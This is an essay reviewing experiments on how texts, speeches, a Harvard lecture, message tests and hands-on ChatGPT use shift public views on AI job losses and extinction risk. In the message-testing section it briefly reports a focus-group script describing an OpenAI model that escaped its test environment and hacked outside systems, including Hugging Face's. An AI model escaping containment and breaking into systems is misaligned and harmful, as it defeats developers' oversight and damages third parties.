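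If Menon and Zhang's four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. For a yes-or-no question with opinion split near 50%, the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 8 points. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 4,400 people per group, or more than 17,000 in all. These figures assume a plain comparison of two groups. Menon and Zhang could have detected somewhat smaller differences by adjusting for age, party and other background differences, or by asking people to answer on a scale.

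If one of the texts had increased support for retraining from 50% to 60%, a comparison with the control group would have detected the change about 94% of the time. It would have detected an increase to 53% only about 18% of the time, though three points would still be several million American adults. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a paragraph with an alarming date does not change opinion greatly, but weak evidence that it has no effect.

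Combining the three groups of readers puts about 1,830 people on one side of the comparison and lowers the smallest detectable difference to about 6.5 points. This may be why concern rose significantly in the combined groups but in only one of the three when they were analyzed separately.

An average effect of zero can also hide opposite changes in different people. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings on automation's likely effects on the labour market. Golin and Rauh describe this as a reassuring message that automation would have no net effect on employment. Concern fell on average, but demand for policies rose among some readers and fell among others, depending on their prior beliefs about the future of work.

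### Three speeches from an invented politician

A much larger experiment followed in 2024. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a discussion paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November.

They began with a quiz, and paid participants 50 cents, in dollars or euros, if they answered one randomly chosen question correctly. One question asked how language models such as ChatGPT work. In the control group, 24% correctly answered that the models predict patterns. The other options were that they follow an elaborate set of predefined rules and that they have developed a form of intelligence by replicating the human brain. Random guessing among the three options would be right 33% of the time, so many participants held a mistaken idea rather than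 no idea at all. The brain answer is understandable, since engineers call these systems neural networks, but they don't resemble people in the way it implies.

Participants also estimated how many industrial robots their country had per 1,000 workers. Only about 12% came within five of the correct number, and most guessed too high. So people can overestimate how far automation has already gone, even if they underestimate how fast AI will improve. None of the questions covered the speed of AI progress, so even a perfect score would not show how well a person understands how AI is progressing.

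Battiston and colleagues then randomly assigned participants to read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician, or no speech. The optimistic speech promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs, lower wages and profits for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech called the outcome uncertain, set out both possibilities and promised to promote AI while protecting workers. The speeches contained no dates or statistics.

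Participants were then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. In the control group, 64% said yes. The table gives the change in percentage points for readers of each speech, adjusted for background differences. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| Wanted politicians to intervene | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
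| All three countries | −2.6* | +4.0* | +6.7* |
| United States | −5.7* | +2.8 | +6.3* |
| Germany | −2.4 | +0.3 | +2.7 |
| Italy | +0.4 | +8.5* | +10.8* |

The effect of the pessimistic speech is the most certain result. The fall of 2.6 points after the optimistic speech is less certain and comes mostly from the United States. Battiston and colleagues write that simpler tests confirm their results, but for that fall the simpler test in their appendix gives a p-value of 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also describe the findings as similar across countries, but the pessimistic speech had four times as large an effect in Italy as in Germany. A rough calculation suggests that chance would rarely produce a gap that wide, so the average for the three countries is a poor guide to any one of them.

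Participants also wrote down arguments for or against intervention. Readers of the pessimistic speech were 12.1 percentage points more likely than the control group to mention job losses. Some of this difference probably comes from people repeating the speech, because they had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. Those questions also made the groups less comparable. Some people, especially younger, poorer and less educated ones, gave up at that point, while the control group had no speech to answer questions about. Battiston and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on age, gender, education, income and employment, and the effects became slightly stronger. Reweighting can't correct for differences they didn't measure, such as patience.

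The speeches had much the same effect on people who knew little about AI and automation as on everyone else. They also tended to weaken people's existing opinions. The pessimistic speech made optimists in particular more likely to mention job losses, and the optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists.

### From wanting action to signing a petition

Participants could also choose to support one of three real Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches. The optimistic speech lowered willingness to sign any petition by 3.0 points, and the balanced speech lowered it by 3.5. The pessimistic speech, which had raised demand for intervention the most, had no significant effect. People can thus become more convinced that politicians should act without becoming more willing to sign a petition asking them to.

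Most of the fall in signatures after the balanced speech came from fewer people signing the optimistic petition. This fall counts against balanced information only if more signatures are always better. Someone who has just learned that the outcome is uncertain may sensibly decline to sign a petition based on the assumption that it will be good.

Participants over 65 were an exception. The pessimistic speech raised their willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points. Battiston and colleagues checked many subgroups, and some would differ by chance, but this result is much too strong to be a typical fluke.

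About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3%, or 320 people, did. That is roughly one in fifteen of those who had said they would. Some of the others may still have been sincere. The polling company had insisted that the link come at the very end of the survey, when some people may have lost interest or forgotten, and signing on a public website exposes a person's name. Even so, relying on stated intentions alone would have greatly exaggerated how much people were about to do.

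Battiston and colleagues could not match names on Change.org to the speech each person had read, so the 320 signatures can't show whether the speeches affected real signing. Their conclusion that politicising AI reduces mobilisation is therefore based on what people said they would do, and on two of the three speeches.

A couple of months later they surveyed 2,991 participants again and found no remaining differences in demand for intervention. They suggest that a speech of this kind brings a subject to mind only briefly, while the effects of factual information tend to last longer. But with about 750 people per group, the second survey could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, and the largest original effect was 6.7 points. If half of that effect had remained, they would probably have missed it.

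### Why only one experiment found policy effects

In both experiments, gloomy claims about jobs made people more concerned about employment in general but had little effect on their expectations for their own work. Menon and Zhang's respondents hardly changed their estimates, and Battiston and colleagues' speeches had no significant effect on how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. This fits the earlier surveys, in which people worried more about other people's jobs than their own.

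The two experiments appear to conflict on policy, and sample size explains part of the conflict. An experiment with 610 people per group would detect a 6.7-point effect only about two times in three, and a 4.0-point effect about three times in ten. Menon and Zhang could easily have found no effect even if their texts had worked as well as the speeches.

They also asked about specific policies, such as a basic income or a limit on automation, and opinions on these are harder to change because each has drawbacks and opponents. It is easier to agree that politicians should intervene, since people can imagine whatever intervention they like. When Battiston and colleagues asked about particular policies, all three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution. Readers seem to have been responding more to the reminder of the subject than to the argument in the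 speech. The texts also differed, since a politician who promises to protect workers gives readers a response to support, while a forecast of job losses describes only the threat.

Worry about work may have little effect on policy views. The Journal of Politics blog's *Does Job Insecurity Shape Policy Preferences?* describes an experiment, not specific to AI, in which reminders of labour market risk made people feel less secure but did not change their support for more generous unemployment insurance, or their views on how long it should last and who should qualify. Someone can fear losing her job and still think benefits are high enough, or doubt that the government would spend the money well.

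### Information about a person's own job

Golin and Rauh surveyed 4,284 American workers and job-seekers. They first asked each person how likely it was that automation, robots or AI would make them lose their job, or stop them finding one, within ten years. The average answer was 35%. They then told people in the treatment groups the average risk for their own occupation, which was bad news for some and good news for others. People can assume that a forecast for the whole economy applies to somebody else, but that is harder to do with a figure for their own occupation.

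Workers who received the worst news, a risk 50 to 100 points above their own estimate, preferred an average income tax rate 4 points higher and a basic income about twice as large. Few workers can have seen a gap that large, so these figures describe an extreme case. People who received bad news were also more likely to say they would join a union, but less likely to want to vote in the next presidential election.

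They were no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. But *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) cites a study by Lergetporer and colleagues in which workers underestimated how easily their occupations could be automated, and changed their training plans when told. Information about one's own job seems more likely than a national forecast to affect plans and policy views, but it doesn't reliably get people to retrain, and both studies measured intentions rather than actions. Retraining also depends on whether people think a useful course exists, and a risk figure doesn't give them that information.

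Personal information about job risk is only as reliable as the figure behind it. Golin and Rauh's figures were averages of what other workers had feared in a 2020 survey, even when they attributed them to Oxford experts. They say openly that they wanted to shift beliefs, not to defend the figures as forecasts, which is reasonable in an experiment. But a careers adviser who did the same would be presenting workers' fears as expert forecasts.

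### Reading these results in late 2026

Both main experiments took place in 2024, and the technology has changed a great deal since. Even if METR's time horizons had kept doubling at their slower pace of a little less than twice a year, they would have grown more than twentyfold between March 2024 and November 2026. The text that dated mass job losses to 2026 was then a prediction about events two years away. Readers today could check it against their own workplaces, so anyone repeating the experiment would need new dates.

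They would also have a different control group. In 2024, many people who read nothing in the survey had probably heard little about imminent job losses. Since then, the heads of AI companies have warned of such losses. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reports a warning by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, that within five years AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The 2024 results can't show whether one more warning would add little to what people have already heard, or whether a near date would now seem believable enough to change their answers.

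Which workers feel most at risk may also have changed. In Golin and Rauh's survey, published in January 2023, workers in food preparation and transport put their chance of losing work to automation at nearly one half, among the highest of any occupation. *What is Work For?*, an October 2026 study of American and British workers, found that 40% of white-collar workers thought AI or automation at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers.

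The two surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is rough. But a lesson that still presents automation as mainly a threat to drivers and kitchen staff would now surprise many of the office workers taking it.

Politics has changed too. Battiston and colleagues set out to explain why parties said so little about AI, and at the time they could write speeches that weren't tied to any party. By September 2026 Sanders and Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence, and many Americans might now hear a similar speech as one side's campaign material. Antoniades and colleagues doubt that experiments which ask people to imagine losing their jobs to AI can predict how they will vote. They point to Andrew Yang, who built his 2020 presidential campaign around technological unemployment and failed to win broad support. But his campaign came before ChatGPT, when far fewer voters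 had seen a machine do part of their job.

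## A lecture, a survey and a message test about AI and extinction

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended an hour-long talk at Harvard University on why AI might kill everyone. The speaker was Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on this danger. He and the moderator, Greg Kestin, surveyed the audience before and after the talk (Kestin and Soares 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

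### An hour at Harvard

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One objection was that language models learn from human writing and so may grasp human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

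The main survey question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Before the talk, 129 people answered, and 113 did afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

Among those 89, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares use the midpoint of each range, so they report a rise from 50% to 70%. But 54 people gave the same answer twice, while 29 went up and 6 went down. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Because people chose from seven ranges, the median can only move by whole ranges, and a few people moving to a higher range can be enough to shift it.

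People who had heard least about the subject moved most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all.

| Heard or read before | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

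These groups are small. The 60% is nine people, and a true rate anywhere from about a third to five-sixths would fit the data. The experts are ten people who gave themselves that label. Even if experts moved up as often as the group just below them, there would be about a one-in-twelve chance that nobody in a sample of ten did. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could engage better with the objections, but experts had probably also heard most of the arguments already.

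The survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People who were impressed by the hour of arguments might have been more likely to decide they had known only "a little" beforehand. That could produce some of the pattern even if familiarity made no difference.

### What else could have moved the audience

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they were already worried when they arrived. Their median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, though the researchers' question did not include the assumption about companies. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

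Self-selection limits who the result applies to, though it doesn't explain why the same people gave higher answers an hour later. A sceptic sent by her employer might have given the same answers after the talk, or lower ones. About half of those who attended are also missing from the matched results, which would include anyone who left early in irritation.

There was no control group either. After an hour's thought, people might have changed a hasty first answer regardless of the lecture. Kestin and Soares report that their data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move up than if up and down were equally likely. This is good evidence that the rise wasn't random, but the ratio would be just as large if all 29 had moved up to be polite. People answered shortly after listening to a speaker who plainly hoped to convince them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymous polling reduces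 the pressure to agree but doesn't remove it.

Both authors had also been on stage, and Soares leads an organisation that wants the public to share his view. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and the authors are frank about the paper's limits. But some of their choices about how to analyse and describe the data favour the pattern they found. They used one-sided tests for a rise in every group except the experts, whom they tested for a fall. Ordinary two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, but the main results would hold. An outside analyst would still have been better placed to decide what counted as success.

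An older experiment shows that a control group is easy to add. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander assigned about 3,000 of his readers to one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that AI was dangerous, and the fifth asked whether we live in a simulation. Concern about AI rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and readers of the four AI essays were significantly more concerned afterward than readers of the fifth. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. His readers were not typical, since only 2% had never heard of the debate, and many could guess which essays were meant to persuade them. Those with only a little familiarity moved by 0.8 points, which was not clearly more than everyone else, so the Harvard pattern may not be general.

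The Harvard audience also became more confident in their answers, especially the near-newcomers, whose confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity. But researchers disagree widely about this probability, and a newcomer who becomes much surer of her estimate after hearing one advocate for an hour may understand that disagreement less well than before. The survey did not ask anyone to explain an argument or say why researchers differ.

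### Single arguments and their counterarguments

Most people will never attend such a talk, but they may see one argument in a news story or a post. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four casual polls of about 570 Americans in total, with 500 in the largest poll. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or substantially disempower humanity, then read and rated one short argument and estimated the chance again.

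In the largest poll, 65% of people kept the same estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rise was about 1.3 points. If roughly 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in fifteen, so even this small rise is uncertain.

In the first poll, by contrast, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. AI Impacts thinks this happened because it had printed counterarguments under each argument, and estimates tended to rise in the rounds without them. In one pair from *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the argument is that AI will intensify competition until everyone loses, and the counterargument is that AI's effect on most competitive situations is unclear. AI Impacts' explanation for the poll result is plausible, but people were not randomly assigned to see counterarguments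 or not, and 40 people is a very small sample.

People at Harvard also heard objections, but their estimates rose. Soares answered each objection there, whereas readers of the first poll saw the objection last. One commenter on the AI Impacts post suggested adding a reply to every counterargument, which might cancel the effect or reverse it again. Which side comes last may matter as much as whether the audience hears both, so a teacher who wants to be fair has to decide where to end the exchange of arguments.

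Other results make it doubtful that people were weighing the arguments at all. AI Impacts included a control argument that humanity should be afraid because AI might contribute a great deal to making music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though it was also the third worst at raising estimates. The way people entered their estimates also affected the results. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. Those who chose between buttons gave much lower estimates to begin with, perhaps because two of the buttons were for under 1% and 1–5%.

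The argument that experts are worried was the worst at raising estimates. Another commenter noticed a likely reason: its text used 5% as an example of the experts' probability. The median respondent in the polls had started at 11%, which means many respondents had just learned that experts were less worried than they were. If they lowered their estimates for that reason, they had learned something accurate from the argument, even though it didn't persuade them to worry more.

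Asking people whether a text changed their minds produces much higher numbers. Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 people read one of four short texts about the dangers and then asked how it had affected them. Of these, 79% said they were more concerned. He had no control group, didn't record their views beforehand, and recruited 20 of the 100 from friends and family. The texts differed from those of AI Impacts, but the gap between 79% and 20% is so large that the way of asking probably explains much of it, since it is easy to tell someone that his article made you think.

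### Choosing between eighteen messages

Campaigners often want to know what would make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, meaning the danger of extinction. Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among 18-to-24-year-olds.

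The survey used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the one most likely to make her take action, such as signing a petition, and the one least likely to. In its simplest form, a message's score is

score = (times chosen as most − times chosen as least) / times shown

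With these numbers, respondents saw each message about 3,500 times in total. If they chose a message as most likely 1,200 times and as least likely 500 times, it would score +0.2. The method ranks messages well because people can't give every message the top rating.

But the ranking is only relative, because people had to choose even if they would never sign a petition or would sign for any of the messages. The extinction messages could have come last whether all 18 messages worked well or none did. There was no comparison group that saw no message, and nobody had to act. As with the petitions in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, far fewer people might act than say they would.

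People are also poor judges of which messages will motivate them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a trial of climate advertisements on 350,000 people. People said gentle, polite messages would motivate them more, but urgent ones that told them what to do worked better. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups raise a similar doubt about their winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

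A British trial does include some real behaviour. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on LessWrong, reports that in March 2026 Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and extinction 14. The index appears to set the top score at 100, so 14 shouldn't be read as 14% of people. As in Trippenbach and colleagues' results, extinction mobilised people least, but job loss scored well below the top.

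The essay also says that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work. Their paper also cites Seismic's research but describes such concern as steady at around 60%. Anyone using falling concern as evidence against extinction warnings would need to find out which figure is right.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred this from other fields and have not tested it on AI. Focus groups in July and August 2026 give some support to the last explanation (Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026)). Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. The first script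 cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Conservatives then found catastrophic risk much more plausible.

Focus groups can't show how large such an effect would be nationally, and Engagious made other changes to the script, dropping the claim that AI makes people dumber and admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. In the first round, participants had supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner seeking those laws might not need to mention extinction.

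A message can mobilise people without informing them. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm, such as the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, and accept that such stories can make people think these deaths are more common than they are. That may be acceptable in a campaign, but a teacher would have to add how often such deaths happen, or say that nobody knows. People also learn little about AI's trajectory from warnings about jobs and children. A parent could join a campaign for age limits on chatbots without learning that AI is improving quickly, or that experts disagree about where it will lead.

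Trippenbach and colleagues hope that such campaigns will still help against the larger dangers, because laws on safety testing, audits and liability would cover both. They also warn that governments might stop at parental controls.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

Critics have long argued that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about existential threats, another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*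 so that the groups would differ in content rather than tone.

In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale, and their rating for immediate harms by 0.18. In the third experiment, the rises were 0.25 and 0.12, but the 0.12 rise was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. Such corrections matter because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses.

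One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of significance after correction. The third experiment found an increase of 0.11 points. A rough calculation from its p-value gives a 95% range of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

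The experiments make it hard to argue that a few alarming headlines cause readers to stop caring about bias or misinformation. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, notes that they leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It points out that readers can give high ratings to both extinction and these other dangers, while a parliamentary committee has limited time and a foundation has limited money.

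*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the critics' argument into steps and questions several of them. For example, the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the spread of talk about extinction and any surge in AI investment that followed. The paper accepts that such talk could distract if it were very abstract, dealt only with systems that don't yet exist and explicitly played down present harms, all of which a lecturer can avoid.

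### Whether to give the warning

Some campaigners think the public should hear about extinction directly. Wilson argues that governments rarely act on large threats until ordinary people demand it, and that most people who dismiss the danger have never had it explained. Another argument is that, if the risk is real, the people who would die have a right to know about it, whether or not they then act. A patient likewise has a right to hear about a 5% risk from an operation, even if she would rather not. *Big bang, low bar* defends public discussion against a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". As the title suggests, even a small chance of an enormous loss deserves attention.

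Trippenbach and colleagues also take the danger seriously and object only to leading with it. Other critics think the warning is false. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion argues that intelligence is not one measurable quantity, that AI can't keep improving itself without limit, and that AI systems will not develop their own goals. It says that frightening people with such a fantasy could drown out a more sober debate about regulation, and that AI might help prevent other disasters, for example by designing vaccines.

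The essay's point about limits is weaker than it looks. Nearly every process levels off eventually, but AI might not do so until after it became dangerous. The break-in that Engagious described to its focus groups also shows that AI can behave in ways its developers did not want, although hacking a company is very far from exterminating humanity. Neither point shows that extinction is likely.

In 2022 interviews reported in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, some specialists complained that popular stories about superintelligence keep the public from understanding what AI can currently do. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The article adds that when wealthy countries treat extinction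 as the most important risk, they may overlook people elsewhere whom AI could harm first.

Both sides could accept a lesson that reported the researchers' median of 5%, their average of 16.2%, and the reasons some people's estimates are much higher or lower than either. At Harvard, where the audience began at 50%, such a lesson might well have lowered people's estimates. A teacher needn't consider that a failure, though a campaigner probably would.

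## Demonstrations and hands-on use of AI

Participants in the experiments so far read or heard claims about AI. A bookkeeper who reads that AI can reconcile accounts has to take someone's word for it. If she watches a program do it, or uses one on her own accounts, she can judge the result herself. It's less clear whether this gives her a better idea of where AI is heading, because researchers have mostly measured people's fears and policy views after such an experience rather than what they learned.

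Experience with AI may influence people where information about it has little effect. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, review earlier experiments that told people about automation and find that these had at best modest effects on support for social policy. In one series of studies, Zhang changed people's factual beliefs about the risk from automation without changing the policies they wanted. Haslberger and colleagues add that real exposure to a technology can change behaviour even where information about it doesn't.

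### Watching AI do one's own job

For *What If You See It?*, an unpublished 2025 manuscript, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Aina Gallego and Piero Stanig showed workers videos of large language models performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. This is a good approach because people who expect AI to take only other people's jobs will find that harder to believe after watching it do their own. According to a one-sentence summary by Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for traditional redistribution.

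That summary doesn't give the number of workers, their country, what the control group watched, or the size or direction of the effect, though an increase is by far the most likely reading. Haslberger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Gallego and others in which information about technological risks raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensating people who lose out from it. A worker who has just watched software do her main task may prefer keeping her job to getting benefits after losing it.

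### Using ChatGPT for half an hour

Haslberger and colleagues had people use AI themselves. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts and gave them three office tasks. Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answered questions about a complicated passage. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone then answered questions about their job security, AI and social policy. The whole survey took about 28 minutes.

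Before the experiment, Haslberger and colleagues registered their predictions that people who used ChatGPT would fear more for their jobs, think worse of AI and want more generous social policies. Only the third was correct. Users favoured more progressive social policies than the control group and placed themselves further to the left. They were no more likely to think that technology, or a colleague who was better at using it, would replace them. They thought better of AI and were less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want government limits on its use.

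Haslberger and colleagues explain this as sociotropic concern, meaning concern for society rather than oneself. Someone who finds ChatGPT useful may expect to benefit from it, see that others will not, and want the state to help those people. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers developed it after their original theory had failed, and another experiment would have to test it.

The finding about job security is also weaker than it sounds. A study with groups of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 9 percentage points or more on a yes-or-no question where opinion is evenly split. So half an hour with ChatGPT probably didn't frighten people badly, but it could have worried a few of them.

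The choice of participants also matters, because many people with a ChatGPT account in the summer of 2023 must already have known what it could do, including those in the control group. The experiment therefore compares people who had just used ChatGPT with people who had just gone without it, a smaller contrast than between users and people who have never tried AI. The abstract of the journal version, *Rage against the machine?* (2025), no longer calls the sample "near-representative".

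### Why watching and using might differ

If Anelli's videos did raise workers' support for restricting AI, they had the opposite effect to the other experiment, in which using AI reduced that support. Using AI also made people more supportive of social policy, whereas the videos did not increase workers' support for redistribution.

The choice of task is one possible reason. A translator who watches a model translate sees it doing the work she is paid for. If she uses it to tidy up an email, it saves her ten minutes on a chore without replacing that work. Control may also matter, because a viewer watches the software work alone, while a user instructs it, corrects it and can take some credit for the result.

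The questions also differed. Classic redistribution means moving money from richer to poorer people, while the social policies that Haslberger and colleagues discuss include retraining and a job guarantee. A worker might want retraining or a job guarantee without wanting redistribution. The British participants were also early adopters and may have been unusually confident of keeping up.

Nobody has separated these explanations. A researcher could do so by randomly assigning workers to watch AI or use it, on either their own core task or a general office chore. If the task mattered most, workers would react badly to AI doing their core task whether they watched it or used it.

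### Heavy users and the fear of replacement

Most people get to know AI over months of ordinary work, which a half-hour experiment can't reproduce. For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, a paper presented at the National Bureau of Economic Research, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026. About 7,500 of them used generative AI at work.

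On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. The average was 25% among those who used it at work and 18% among those who didn't. Among users, each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even when Hartley and colleagues compared people of similar backgrounds in the same broad group of occupations. The median user spent five hours a week with AI, so someone who used it for 25 hours would typically give an estimate about 6 points higher than the median user's.

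Fear of AI also varied with what people used it for. Hartley and colleagues divided users into a more fearful and a less fearful half and compared the tasks they gave to AI. The more fearful half were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics, designing technology and maintaining equipment. Nearly half of the less fearful used it for writing, compared with about a third of the more fearful. Respondents chose from a list of 35 tasks, so one or two of the differences could easily be due to chance, but the gap for writing is large.

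Hartley and colleagues think workers learn what AI can do by using it. Someone who has AI polish her prose sees it as an assistant, while a programmer who watches it write working code discovers that it can do the central part of her job. But these workers were not randomly assigned to use AI heavily or lightly. A frightened programmer may practise with AI every evening to avoid falling behind, in which case fear causes use. A company that pushes its staff to use AI may also be planning to cut jobs, and staff who notice may be afraid for that reason. Comparing people within broad occupational groups doesn't rule out either possibility.

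The comparison between users and non-users is also weak because, until March 2026, Hartley and colleagues asked only people who used AI at work about job loss. The figures for non-users therefore come from a single round and can't show whether non-users became more afraid as AI improved.

Other surveys suggest the opposite. EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, an analysis of an American survey, found that workers who use AI worry much less about its effects on their own careers and the economy. People's other beliefs predicted their worry better than their age, income, party or use of AI did. In *What is Work For?*, workers who reported more AI in their jobs also had more favourable views of its wider effects. These are correlations too, and people who like AI are presumably more willing to use it.

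Some of the conflict may arise because Hartley and colleagues asked for a probability, while EIG measured worry. An accountant who uses AI every day might think she has a one-in-four chance of losing her job but feel calm because she expects her new skills to get her another. A colleague who has never used AI might put their own chance at one in ten and be very worried. A survey that asked the same people both questions would show whether this is common.

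It's also unclear whether the heavy users' fears are more accurate. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant change in job advertisements or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI, and they conclude that the fears "are not borne out". That conclusion is premature, because the first workers answered the question in the spring of 2025 and the two years it covered end in the spring of 2027.

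There are better reasons to think workers overestimate the risk. In one part of their paper, Hartley and colleagues report that American workers put their chance of losing a job for any reason at 13% a year, and in another part at 16–18%. Over two years, that is 24–33%. A 20% chance of losing a job to AI alone would be well over half of the total. Workers may have become much more pessimistic since those earlier surveys, but people also tend to give a danger a higher probability when a question names only that danger.

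To find out what people learn from prolonged use of AI, a researcher could work with a large employer that was about to introduce it. If the firm gave randomly chosen teams access six months before the rest, any difference between the two groups' expectations of AI would come from using it. The researcher could also ask both groups to predict which of twenty tasks the system would complete correctly, then run the tasks and score the predictions. This would measure knowledge of AI, which none of these surveys of fear can measure.

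### Managers who could act on what they saw

Workers can often do little at work with what they learn about AI. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) reports a survey of Danish workers. Among those who believed ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, only about 23% planned to use it within two weeks. They named employer restrictions and a need for training as the main obstacles. Managers have a say in both, so they are a promising audience for anyone who wants institutions to prepare.

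*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski et al., 2026) describes a November 2025 experiment in which about 2,000 American and British managers each watched one of three two-minute videos, assigned at random. One summarised research on how AI raises productivity, another summarised research on how it may displace workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then rated how likely they were to adopt AI in their teams, argue for it within the firm, and hire or lay off staff.

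The video about displacement lowered managers' intentions to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, so about two-thirds of those who saw it scored below the neutral group's average. It also lowered their staffing intentions by 0.2 standard deviations, with the largest drop among managers who had been planning to hire. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, and Merritt and colleagues can rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

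The managers' existing beliefs probably explain much of this difference. Before the videos, more than 70% felt positive about AI, about three-quarters said their teams used it at least weekly, and only 13% expected it mainly to displace workers. Most of them therefore learned nothing new from praise for AI. The praise did make managers more willing to promote AI if their teams used it little. This gives educators a reason to find out what an audience believes before choosing what to show it.

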